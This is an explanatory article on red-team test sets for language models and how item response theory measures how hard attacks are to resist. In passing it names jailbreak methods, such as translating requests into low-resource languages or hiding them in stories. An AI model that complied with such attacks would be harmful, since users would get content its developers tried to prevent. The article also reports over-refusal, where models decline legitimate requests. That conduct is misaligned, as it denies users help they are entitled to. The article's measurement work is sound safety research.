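# How well adversarial red-team test sets cover the range of attack difficulty

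## Red-team test sets and what attack difficulty means

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to learn where it fails. With language models, this mostly involves sending inputs meant to draw out something the developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for a crime or another person's private data. A red-team test set is a fixed collection of these attacks that evaluators run against multiple models to compare them. Nearly every current model resists some attacks, while others defeat nearly every model. How the attacks in a set are spread between those extremes determines which models evaluators can tell apart with it.

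The term "red team" became popular in the United States through Cold War military simulations, in which the enemy team was red and the home team was blue. Security professionals adopted it, and AI developers took it from cybersecurity, according to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre. In cybersecurity, a red team tries to break into a building or a network. An AI red team may only type prompts, and CSET thinks the shared name causes confusion. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers both kinds of work by defining the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Test sets mostly involve prompting, where a trick that gets round a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak.

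### Finding a failure and measuring robustness

Much red teaming aims to find out whether a model will ever fail in a particular way, such as by revealing a confidential password, and a single conversation in which it does is enough to show this. In 2023, thousands of people signed up for a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, where they tried to get eight language models to do such things as expose a fake credit card number. One success was a finding, however many attempts had failed before it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes current exercises as ending as soon as harmful content appears. The paper objects that this leaves open what a user could do with the content, but stopping there is sensible when the goal is to find failures.

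A search that finds no flaws is harder to interpret than one that does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risk is low, since teams with little time or access often miss flaws. The results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds they complete.

The other use of red teaming is to quantify a model's robustness, meaning its capacity to resist attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that red teaming used to supply qualitative information about vulnerabilities, but researchers increasingly use it to claim that one system is safer than another. A single example is nearly useless for that purpose. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that one example demonstrates a vulnerability but does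 not establish how consistently the attack works across requests and models. The choice of attacks therefore matters a great deal when measuring robustness.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from a security vendor's research lab, illustrates the gap between the two uses with some arithmetic. The first question is whether a model can produce a given harmful output at all. If the testing procedure raises a false alarm 5% of the time, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce that output by 20 (1/0.05). A clean result barely changes those odds, however many prompts the test used.

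Suppose a model passes all 520 prompts in a test set. If its harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, this result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the factor is only about 1.3, which is almost no evidence. These figures assume roughly independent trials. Kaur also insists that a harm rate depends on the attacks, the scoring rule and how the testers drew their sample, as well as on the model. Passing 520 weak attacks therefore supports a claim only about weak attacks.

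### What goes into an attack success rate

Every attack has a goal, which is the undesirable thing the attacker wants from the model, such as a letter that falsely accuses someone to their employer. An attack item is one adversarial prompt, conversation or task in a test set, scored as either "resisted" or "successful". One goal can lead to many items, since an attacker can ask for the letter outright, hide the request inside a story or translate it into another language.

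A judge decides whether the attack worked. It may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the success criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a company's policy. Evaluators want to know whether an attack meets the criterion, but they have only the judge's decision to go on.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge marks as achieved, under a stated rule for counting attempts. The name is slightly misleading because the usual calculation counts each goal once, no matter how many responses the attacker collected for it.

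An attack's ASR can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attack methods against three models on 50 harmful requests. One method translated the requests into languages for which models have little training data. A keyword rule, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave this method an ASR of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A language model judge, instructed to check for refusal and rate how specific and convincing the answer was, gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers then read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

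Without independent human labels, the study could not determine which judge was wrong when they disagreed. The 31 translations do suggest that the keyword rule counted many non-answers as successful attacks. Estimates of attack difficulty can therefore depend on the judge, since the same attack can look extremely strong under one and weak under another.

Attack items come from programs, language models, crowds or specialists. Programs and language models usually generate them by varying or optimising prompts until some work. Crowds can be paid workers, contest entrants or members of the public. *Reality Check* (2025) notes that these people need no experience of adversarial testing and may run into failures that experts would not anticipate. Specialists have a background in security or in the subject of the attack. In practice these sources are mixed, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on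 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the state of the art as a combination of automated and manual attacks.

### Difficult for whom?

Attack difficulty, in the sense that comes from educational testing, is how hard an attack is for the model under test to resist, not how hard it is for the attacker to succeed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) treats models as test-takers, prompts as items and safe responses as correct answers. An item's difficulty is then the level of robustness at which a model resists it half the time, so stronger attacks are more difficult items. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate item difficulty and the robustness of the tested models together from the pattern of responses. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026)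 defines difficulty in the same direction, so a higher value means that even relatively safe models tend to respond unsafely.

Some of the jailbreak literature uses "hard" in the opposite sense. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated attempts at the same task. It applies the same equations to mathematical problems and jailbreak prompts, and in both cases a hard problem is one where any single attempt has a tiny chance of success. For a mathematical problem, this is the ordinary meaning of the word. For a jailbreak prompt, the attacker makes the attempt, so a "hard" prompt is one that the model almost always resists, which makes it an easy item on the educational scale.

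A single text can use both conventions. In its main argument, the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, defines hard adversarial items as sophisticated attacks that only the most robust models withstand. But in a box on the results of Schaeffer and colleagues, the model's score represents its vulnerability, and a prompt is more difficult the less likely it is to succeed. Both conventions are coherent, but an attack that succeeds twice in a hundred tries is very easy under the first and very hard under the second. Readers therefore need to check whether "difficulty" means difficulty for the model or for the attacker.

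### What a test can miss, and what it can pick up by accident

Validity is the extent to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure, and researchers can assess it with several forms of evidence. A construct is the attribute that a score is meant to measure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, describes a score that no longer tracks its construct as having lost construct validity. A measurement can be precise without being valid. Chouldechova and colleagues give the hypothetical example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition without error, but the results would have nothing to do with safety.

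Tests go wrong mainly by being too easy or too hard for some of the people who take them. If a teacher tries to rank pupils by mathematical ability using only arithmetic questions, the strong mathematicians all get full marks and the teacher cannot rank them. An olympiad paper has the opposite problem, because the beginners all get zero even though some know much more than others. Both papers suffer from construct underrepresentation, which means that they fail to sample part of what they claim to measure.

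The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter compares a red-team set made only of weak attacks to an arithmetic test for strong mathematicians, because it has too few attacks at the difficulty where robust models differ. A set made only of expert attacks is like an olympiad exam, since it may contain nothing that a fragile model could resist. Repeating a test does not reveal this kind of defect, since the strong mathematicians would get full marks in arithmetic every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, observes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically under-covering what it is meant to measure.

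The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, which means score differences caused by something other than the construct. If the teacher writes the arithmetic questions in dense prose, weak readers lose marks because of their reading. In red teaming, the standard example is over-refusal. A model that declines every sensitive request, including legitimate ones, will resist almost any attack, and its high score partly reflects a general unwillingness to answer. Data from more than a hundred models show some sign of this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests on two benchmarks tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Refusal scores are still meaningful, but correlations of that size are a good reason to include benign requests alongside the attacks, as the Stanford chapter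 recommends.

Irrelevant variance can also distort the apparent difficulty of single items. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested a small open-weight model on requests in six languages and had to drop the ones about copyright. The model would reproduce song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics, and this inability would have looked like restraint. The opposite error occurs when a set labels a harmless request as harmful. The Stanford chapter gives an example that Chouldechova and colleagues found, a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Well-behaved models will answer it, so it will look like a very strong attack.

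### Coverage of topics and coverage of difficulty

When red teamers speak of coverage, they usually mean topics. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, defines coverage as a comprehensive view of a system's entire "harm surface", which testers organise with taxonomies of harms and attack types. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has this kind of structure: it reports results for eleven hazards, among them violent crimes and sexual content, and for several categories of attack. (In work on repeated attempts, "coverage" has yet another meaning, the share of problems that someone solves within a given number of tries.)

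A test set can cover every harm category and attack type without covering difficulty. To cover difficulty, it needs attacks at every level of strength at which the models of interest differ. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 weak attacks, ten for each of ten harm categories, and includes every attack type on a standard list. A colleague writes another 100 for the same categories and attack types, but these range from weak to strong. They then test three models on both sets.

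| Attacks resisted, out of 100 | Weak attacks only | Weak to strong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 25 |
| Model B | 99 | 55 |
| Model C | 99 | 85 |

Both sets cover the same topics. The weak set is enough to show that A is fragile, but it gives B and C the same score, although C is far more robust. An evaluator who checked only the list of categories would miss this problem. A set can also cover the range of difficulty but leave out topics. For example, 100 fraud attacks carefully graded from weak to strong would rank the three models on fraud but would not test them on weapons.

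The Anthropic Red Team collection, a real test set, comes close to the first column. It consists of adversarial dialogues that people wrote on a broad range of topics. Spagliardi and colleagues analysed the results of 77 models on it, and 67 had a safety score above 0.95. Broad topic coverage does not always lead to such high scores. AIR-Bench 2024 spans 314 fine-grained risk categories, and none of the 82 models in the same analysis scored above 0.95 on it.

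A single topic can also supply both weak and strong test items, depending on how the attacker presents the request. When testers put the requests in the MLCommons benchmark plainly, systems gave unsafe responses to only 1.56% of those about violent crimes. When testers applied jailbreaks to the same underlying requests, the unsafe rate was at least 14.78% for each of the eleven hazards.

Widening a test set's topic coverage sometimes widens its range of attack difficulty too. Gaikwad argues that an attacker cannot find a harm that is missing from a fixed set, however hard they search it. He is mainly concerned with languages and cultural contexts that English-speaking developers leave out. He ran a small experiment with 75 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, but it gave 35 in 375 when the requests were machine-translated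 into five other languages. The translations widened the set's topic coverage and also added stronger items. The evidence is thin because the experiment tested only one model, and no native speaker checked the labels, which came from a small classifier.

A limited budget forces a trade-off between covering many kinds of attack and including difficult ones. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter compares two ways to spend 50 hours: 50 testers each spend one hour across many attack categories, or five experts each spend ten hours on a single category. The larger group covers more of the attack surface, while the experts produce harder items, which can separate highly robust models. The chapter recommends setting a minimum number of items per category and a target spread of difficulty within each category in advance. These requirements are demanding, since even ten harm categories at four levels of difficulty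 make forty combinations, and a set of 100 items has only two or three for each.

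## How difficulty determines which models a test can separate

Evaluators learn little from an attack that a model almost always or almost never resists, and most from one whose result they can't predict. If they know the difficulty of each attack in a set, they can use item response theory to calculate how well the set will separate two models before running it on either.

### The two-parameter model

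The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter and Spagliardi and colleagues both use the two-parameter logistic model, which gives the probability that a model resists an attack:

P(resist) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's robustness and b is the attack's difficulty, both on the same scale. The probability depends only on the gap between them. It is one half when θ equals b, approaches 1 as θ rises above b, and approaches 0 as θ falls below b.

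The remaining parameter, a, is the attack's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of resisting the attack rises as robustness passes the attack's difficulty. If a is 1.5, a model one unit above the attack's difficulty resists it 82% of the time, and a model one unit below resists it 18% of the time. If a is only 0.5, those figures are 62% and 38%, so the attack separates the two models much less well. An introductory textbook, *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, gives 0.5 to 2 as the usual range of a in well-maintained collections of test questions, and its exercises keep b between −3 and 3.

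Spagliardi and colleagues warn that fitted values of a and b are relative to the group of models that supplied the responses, so an attack with b = 2 is strong against that group but may be weak against next year's models.

### Information and standard error

Lord's *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952) is an early monograph on this approach. Lord argued that a test distinguishes well between two people of nearly equal ability where the expected score rises steeply with ability compared with how much scores scatter among people of the same ability.

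The same reasoning works for a single attack. The expected score is P, the chance of resisting, and under the two-parameter model it rises at a rate of aP(1 − P). The variance of the score, which measures its scatter, is P(1 − P). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the attack's Fisher information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when P is one half, and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. An attack is therefore most informative about models whose robustness matches its difficulty. With a = 1.5, the information is 0.56 for such a model, 0.34 for a model one unit away, 0.10 at two units and 0.006 at four.

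Test information, I, is the sum of the information from each attack in a set, provided the results are independent for a model of given robustness. The standard error of the robustness estimate is then roughly 1/√I. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* gives an example of a five-question test with an information of 2.383 at ability θ = 0, which makes the standard error 0.65. About 68% of the estimates for a test-taker at that level should fall within 0.65 of the true value.

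### Three sets of 30 attacks

Suppose an evaluator has three sets of 30 attacks, all with a = 1.5. Every attack in the weak set has b = −2, and every attack in the strong set has b = 2. The mixed set has six attacks at each of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The formulas give these standard errors for a fragile model, a middling one and a robust one:

| | Fragile model (θ = −2) | Middling model (θ = 0) | Robust model (θ = 2) |
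|---|---|---|---|
| Weak set | 0.24 | 0.57 | 2.45 |
| Strong set | 2.45 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Mixed set | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The weak set is the best of the three sets for measuring fragile models, because all 30 of its attacks are at the right level for them, but it is nearly useless for robust models. The mixed set is less precise than the weak set for fragile models and than the strong set for robust ones, but it gives a usable estimate for all three models.

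Two robust models, one at θ = 2 and the other at θ = 3, would fail an average of 0.07 and 0.02 of the 30 attacks in the weak set. Both would get a perfect score about 91% of the time, so the weak set would rarely separate them. They would fail about 4.5 and 1.5 attacks on the mixed set, and 15 and 5.5 on the strong set. With only 30 attacks, one run of the mixed set could still leave some doubt about which model is more robust, but the difference would start to show.

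The figure of 2.45 is unreliable because the formula 1/√I is an approximation that works when a test supplies plenty of information and fails when it supplies this little. The model at θ = 2 has a 93% chance of resisting all 30 weak attacks. After a perfect score, the best-fitting estimate of θ is infinite, because every increase in θ makes that score more likely. Ippel and Magis compared this kind of approximation with exact standard errors on short tests and found that the exact ones were generally more accurate.

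After a perfect score, reporting a lower bound on θ makes more sense. A model with θ below −0.5 would resist all 30 weak attacks less than 5% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence that the model's θ is above −0.5. It barely helps distinguish a model with θ = 2 from one with θ = 3.

Rerunning the weak set would not reveal this problem, just as rerunning the arithmetic test would not. Lord gives an example from the other end of the scale, a test on which people at an ability of −5 average 0.3 points and people at −3 average 0.31. The test cannot distinguish the two groups, even though scores in that region vary so little that the measurement might seem precise.

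The example also shows why an ASR means little unless we know how difficult the attacks were. If each attack has its own goal and gets one attempt, the middling model has an expected ASR of about 5% on the weak set, 50% on the mixed set and 95% on the strong set, although its robustness has not changed. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, make this criticism of average scores in general. They add that the problem is acute in security testing, where evaluators often adjust their attacks to each model. As a result, two models may have faced attacks of quite different strength.

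### Why more weak attacks help so little

Adding attacks to the weak set reduces its standard error slowly, because the error falls only with the square root of the number of attacks. For the robust model at θ = 2, going from 30 to 120 attacks halves the error from 2.45 to about 1.23. Matching the mixed set's standard error of 0.40 would take more than 1,100 weak attacks. At this level of robustness, one attack with b = 2 supplies as much information as 101 attacks with b = −2.

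Even that calculation overstates how well weak attacks separate models, because it assumes a perfect judge. About one weak attack in 400 succeeds against the model at θ = 2. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of the resisted attacks as successful, 1,100 attacks would produce about three real successes and eleven false ones, so the score would depend mostly on the judge's mistakes.

The Stanford chapter calls highly discriminating attacks the most informative for ranking models, but this is true only for models whose robustness is close to the attack's difficulty. When the two match, an attack with a = 3 supplies four times as much information as one with a = 1.5. For a model two units away, it supplies only about a fifth as much (0.02 against 0.10), because its outcome is even more predictable. If evaluators have a poor idea of how robust a model is, less discriminating attacks are safer because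 they remain informative over a wider range.

### The argument about both ends of the range

The Stanford chapter bases its argument about weak-only and expert-only sets on the two-parameter model. Its claim that easy attacks cannot separate robust models follows directly from the information formula, as the weak set illustrates. Its claim that expert attacks may not separate weaker models also assumes that experts write attacks too strong for those models to resist. But many expert attacks might instead fail on a fragile model, perhaps because they exploit a subtle instruction that it cannot follow. The chapter rightly says only that an expert set "may" have this gap.

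The chapter relies on reasoning and simulated data, not measurements of real test sets. It explains what would happen if a set's attacks were all weak or all strong, but does not establish whether the sets in use are like that.

In practice, the two ends may not be symmetric either. The two-parameter model assumes that a sufficiently fragile model almost never resists a strong attack. In ordinary exams, weak pupils sometimes guess the right answer to hard questions, so psychometricians add a third parameter. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* calculates that, for a question with a = 1.5 and b = 1, a 20% chance of guessing correctly reduces the information at θ = 0 from 0.34 to 0.14.

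A fragile model can resist a strong attack by accident, for example by misunderstanding it or producing gibberish, though this is not quite the same as guessing. If such accidents are common, the strong set is even worse at separating fragile models than the table suggests.

### How the purpose of a test sets the spread it needs

A gap in a test set's difficulty matters only if someone wants to measure models in the missing range. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* distinguishes three kinds of test by purpose. A screening test separates people just below a cutoff from those at or above it. A broad-ranged test compares people across much of the scale. A peaked test lies between these two and measures best where most test-takers are.

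#### Certifying one model

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model's robustness exceeds θ = 1. Spreading attacks evenly across difficulties is less efficient here than concentrating them at the threshold. With 30 attacks all at b = 1, the standard error at the threshold is 0.24. The mixed set gives 0.35, and an evaluator would need 62 attacks in that mixed pattern to match the concentrated set. Attacks at other difficulties still provide some information, but many of them only confirm that the model's robustness is above −2 or below 2, which the regulator did not ask about.

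Lord proved more generally that a test discriminates best at a given level of ability when all its questions are equally difficult and people at that level get half of them right. His proof assumes that every question is equally closely related to ability, though he thought the conclusion would hold much more widely.

A model exactly at the threshold would resist only 15 of the 30 attacks, so the pass mark should be near half, not near 100%. A model one unit below the threshold would resist five or six attacks, and a model one unit above would resist 24 or 25. On the weak set, those two models would resist an average of 28.6 and 29.9 attacks, so a demanding pass mark there would separate them much less well, even though it may sound stricter.

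Lord gives the example of a test that awards a single scholarship to the best of 100 candidates. The two strongest candidates should get its questions right about half the time, even if everyone else gets nearly all of them wrong. Similarly, a company choosing the most robust of 100 models should use attacks that the two strongest models resist about half the time. A set made only of strong attacks would suit this purpose well, though it would be useless for ranking the other 98 models.

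An attack's difficulty does not need to match the threshold exactly. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* builds a ten-question screening test for a cutoff of −1, with difficulties from −1.8 to 0 and moderate discriminations. It then recommends clustering the difficulties more tightly and using more discriminating questions. The information formula gives about 3.5 at the cutoff for the original test and 7.9 for the improved one. Nearly all of the gain comes from the higher discriminations, since moving the original questions exactly onto the cutoff would raise the information only to about 4.0. An attack whose difficulty is off by half a unit therefore loses little information, while one that is off by four units provides almost none.

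#### Ranking many models

Some classic results seem to favor a narrow range of difficulty even when evaluators want to rank every model, a goal that seems to strengthen the case for an even spread. Lord compared five hypothetical 100-question tests, one with questions of equal difficulty and four with different amounts of spread. The equal-difficulty test discriminated best at every ability from −2.5 to 2.5, a range that contained about 99% of the people in his example. He concluded that narrowing the range of difficulty would improve many tests. Gulliksen, in *The Relation of Item Difficulty and Inter-Item Correlation to Test Variance*, also proved that under usual conditions a test becomes more reliable as the variance of its difficulties shrinks.

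Whether a test can concentrate its questions at middle difficulty depends largely on their discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Lord's hypothetical questions had a correlation of about 0.45 with ability, which corresponds to a discrimination parameter (a) of about 0.85 in the logistic model. Questions with such low discrimination give some information about people whose ability is far from the question's difficulty, so a test can concentrate them in the middle without losing much information about the weakest and strongest people.

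With a = 1.5, thirty attacks all at b = 0 would give a smaller standard error than the mixed set only for models within about 1.2 units of the middle. At θ = 2 or θ = −2, the standard error would be 0.57 for the uniform set, compared with 0.40 for the mixed set. Lord himself noted that a test of uniform difficulty gets worse at the extremes when its questions correlate more strongly with one another, so evaluators need to spread attack difficulty more widely when a is higher.

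The best spread of attack difficulty also depends on the models' abilities. Lord pointed out that a test can rank people quite accurately in an ability range where it discriminates poorly, if the people in that range are few and widely spaced. A more precise test may still rank people inaccurately where many have almost identical ability. If most of the models on a leaderboard lie between θ = 1 and θ = 2, an evaluator should choose most of the attacks from that difficulty range. A few easier or harder attacks are enough to place the outliers.

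Spagliardi and colleagues provide some evidence from six real safety benchmarks. They built small subsets of each benchmark by repeatedly adding the item that most reduced the total standard error across a group of models. In a second version, they took items in turn from each quarter of the benchmark's difficulty distribution. They then compared each subset's ranking of ten other models with the full benchmark's ranking, using a correlation in which 1 means identical rankings.

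Forcing a spread raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.84 on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, when the subset had 68 questions. It lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.84 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts, with a subset of 20, and from 0.88 to 0.84 on AIR-Bench 2024, with a subset of only six. On the other three benchmarks, it never changed the correlation by more than 0.02.

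These results suggest that an even spread of difficulty is not always worth having for its own sake. But they don't show whether the full benchmarks have enough strong attacks, because the ranking that counted as correct came from the full benchmark. In a weak benchmark, a quarter of the items may count as "hard" only because the rest are easier.

Uniform precision is difficult to achieve. The mixed set is less precise at θ = 2 than at θ = 0 because its easiest and hardest attacks have others of similar difficulty on only one side. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* advises spreading the difficulties widely and giving the questions at both ends higher discriminations than those in the middle. An evaluator who has no attacks with higher discrimination could add more attacks at the ends instead.

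#### Tracking progress

To track progress, a test set needs attacks that are hard enough for later models as well as current ones. Suppose a developer's current model is at θ = 0 and later versions are expected to reach θ = 3. Thirty attacks at b = 0 would measure the current model very well, with a standard error of 0.24. For a version at θ = 3, the standard error would be about 1.17, and further improvements would barely affect the score. The mixed set would measure that version better, with a standard error of about 0.60, but it too would have few attacks that were strong enough.

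The developer therefore needs some attacks that are too strong to be of much use for testing the current model. An attack with b = 3 and a = 1.5 has an information of only 0.02 for the current model, compared with 0.56 for a model that reaches θ = 3.

A developer can instead replace the attacks as models improve, but then has to put the old and new sets on a common scale. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* gives an example in which the same 16 people took an easy, a medium and a hard test. The software that estimated the difficulties set each test's average to zero, so all three looked equally hard. The differences reappeared only after an adjustment based on the shared test-takers. Without such a link between attack sets, a developer could mistake a change in the attacks for a change in the model.

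## Estimating attack difficulty from model responses

Evaluators can't tell how difficult an attack is from its text, so they run it on a group of models, called the reference panel, and estimate its difficulty from which models resist. This process, called calibration, gives the values of a and b used in the information formula. The estimates are good for attacks in the middle of the panel's range and poor at both ends.

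### The calibration procedure

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their calibration of safety benchmarks as the largest to date. They ran eight benchmarks with a total of 5,255 items on up to 192 chat models. Five of the benchmarks consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The other three test over-refusal, truthfulness and the handling of harm that depends on context, so only 2,732 of the 5,067 items left after cleaning are attack items.

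Calibration starts with choosing a panel of models. The 192 models range from about a billion to about a trillion parameters. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used only 12 models for benchmarks in fields such as mathematics. They ranked the candidates with a public leaderboard, divided the ranking into intervals and took one model from each, plus a few more from the top and bottom. A red-team panel needs a similar spread of robustness, and a capability ranking is only a rough guide to that.

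Model settings matter too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This raised the models' estimated robustness on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 units.

Next, the evaluators run every item on every model. The 192-model study collected one response from each model for each item at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. Hosted models' responses still vary between runs. Across repeated runs, the median model's result changed on 2.8% of the items in Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. It changed on 25% of the items in TruthfulQA, where the judge scores an answer's similarity to reference answers and a small difference can flip the result.

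A judge then scores each response. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the judge each benchmark prescribes, which is a text-matching rule for AdvBench and a language model for HarmBench. The cutoff for a safe response also affects estimated difficulty, because a looser cutoff makes the same attacks look weaker. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* used two language model judges to rate HarmBench responses on a five-point scale, and counted a response as safe only if both gave it a perfect score.

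The results go into a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack. Each cell contains 1 if the model resisted the attack and 0 if the attack succeeded. Evaluators have to estimate model robustness and attack difficulty together from this table, because they judge a model's robustness by the difficulty of the attacks it resists, and judge that difficulty by the robustness of the models the attacks beat.

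To get out of this circle, the software can hold the robustness values fixed while it finds the best a and b for each attack, then hold a and b fixed while it re-estimates robustness, and repeat until the values stop changing. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses this method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead use marginal maximum likelihood. They assume that robustness follows a normal distribution, choose the values of a and b that make the whole table most probable on average over that distribution, and then estimate each model's robustness.

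The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every θ and every b changes neither the gaps between them nor the predicted probabilities. Evaluators commonly set the panel's average robustness to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

Finally, the evaluators check the fit. For each item, Spagliardi and colleagues compared the share of models that answered safely with the share the fitted model predicted. The typical error was below 0.04 on all six of their benchmarks. They note that this check uses the same data as the fit. It is also lenient, because each item has its own difficulty parameter, which can adjust to match that item's average.

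A more demanding check is to hide some of the responses and predict them from the rest. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* did this with a fifth of the HarmBench responses from 81 models. Adding the guessing parameter, which sets a minimum chance of passing, reduced the prediction error (log-loss) from 0.470 to 0.322. Allowing for three kinds of robustness reduced it further, to 0.258, so a single difficulty value per attack does not capture all the variation in the responses.

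Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found some support for a floor on HarmBench, but not on their other benchmarks. They suspect lenient judging is the cause. If they are right, some successful attacks were recorded as resisted, and a fit without a floor may make strong attacks look weaker than they are.

### Why a raw failure rate is not enough

The share of models that an attack beats is a simpler measure of its difficulty, but it can mislead when attacks are run on different models, because it also depends on how robust those models are. Suppose an evaluator runs one attack only on ten robust models (θ = 2) and another only on ten fragile ones (θ = −2), and each attack beats four of its ten. The share is 40% for both, but with a = 1.5, the best estimate of b is 1.7 for the first attack and −2.3 for the second.

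Gaps in the table are hard to avoid in red teaming because providers withdraw old models before anyone can try new attacks on them. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports simulations with 8 to 12 systems in which simple averages became unreliable when data were sparse and items differed in difficulty. The paper acknowledges that generating the data from a two-parameter model favours methods that account for difficulty.

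In a test closer to practice, Stanford AI Lab's *Reliable and Efficient* estimated a test-taker's ability from 50 random items, then predicted its results on 50 others using difficulties learned from the other test-takers. The predictions scored 0.78 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting from the test-taker's average score gave 0.5, as expected, because an average gives the same prediction for every item. The more useful finding is that difficulties estimated from some test-takers helped predict the results of another.

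The failure rate is a much better measure of difficulty when every model faces every attack. Sun and colleagues argue that difficulty should also depend on how capable the failing models are. But with complete data, if all attacks have the same discrimination, the fitted difficulties have the same order as the failure rates and differ only in spacing.

### Estimating discrimination with fewer than 200 models

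Sun and colleagues assume in their main analysis that all items have the same discrimination, a, so they estimate only b for each item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected this assumption. Their fitted values of a varied roughly tenfold within each of eight benchmarks, and likelihood-ratio tests showed that letting a vary improved the fit on all eight by far more than chance would explain.

Another criterion, BIC, favoured equal discrimination on seven of the eight benchmarks. BIC's penalty here is about 5.1 points for each extra parameter, whereas AIC's is 2, and AIC favoured unequal discrimination on all eight. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the size of BIC's penalty, since unequal discrimination required between 200 and 1,300 extra parameters per benchmark, estimated from the responses of about 170 models. The likelihood-ratio tests are good evidence that attacks differ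 in discrimination, but the data may be too limited to identify which attacks have the highest values.

The same researchers measured the size of this problem with a split-half test. They randomly divided the panel in two, fitted each half separately and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Averaged over ten splits, those items retained only 28% of that discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, because many had scored high by chance. In the extreme case, an item happens to separate the more robust models perfectly from the rest, and the best-fitting value of its discrimination, a, is infinite.

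To address this, the researchers added priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that pull extreme estimates towards the middle unless the data strongly support them. Priors on each item's discrimination and intercept raised the retained share to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Part of this gain is automatic, because the priors lower the first half's estimates, which gives the second half lower values to match. Still, evaluators who pick attacks for their high discrimination are much less likely to be misled. The test does not show whether the difficulty estimates are equally stable.

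### Attacks that every model resists, or none does

If every model in the panel resists an attack, lowering b always improves the fit, so the attack has no finite difficulty estimate. If the attack beats every model, raising b always improves the fit, and again there is no finite estimate. Neither kind of attack helps distinguish the models, so researchers usually drop both. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 items that had no variation or no usable responses. Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items with a variance of 0.01 or less when building their subsets. With at most 82 models, this removes only items on which all the models agree, because one model that differs from the rest produces a variance of at least about 0.012.

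Dropping these items makes sense for ranking the panel's models efficiently, but it discards the evidence about both ends of the difficulty range, which a study of coverage needs. Suppose every model in a panel resists the same 60 attacks in a set of 100. After calibration, the remaining 40 may look evenly spread from weak to strong, even though most of the set is too weak to separate these models.

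Whole datasets can drop out for this reason. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* set out to study four datasets of harmful requests, but almost every model passed almost every item in three of them. Only HarmBench had enough variation to calibrate.

Estimates are also less precise near the ends. Suppose robustness in a panel follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each attack has a = 1.5. Even if the evaluators knew a and every model's robustness in advance, their estimates of b would have roughly these standard errors:

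| Models in the panel | Standard error for an attack with b = 0 | Standard error for an attack with b = 3 | Chance that the attack with b = 3 beats every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.46 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 23% |
| 192 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.4% |

Evaluators need about seven times as many models to estimate the strong attack's difficulty as precisely as the middling one's. With only 12 models, they would usually get no finite estimate for the strong attack.

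An attack with a difficulty below 2.4 would beat all 50 models less than 5% of the time. When an attack does beat them all, the evaluators can therefore keep it and record its difficulty as "probably above 2.4", though they can't tell whether it is 3 or 6.

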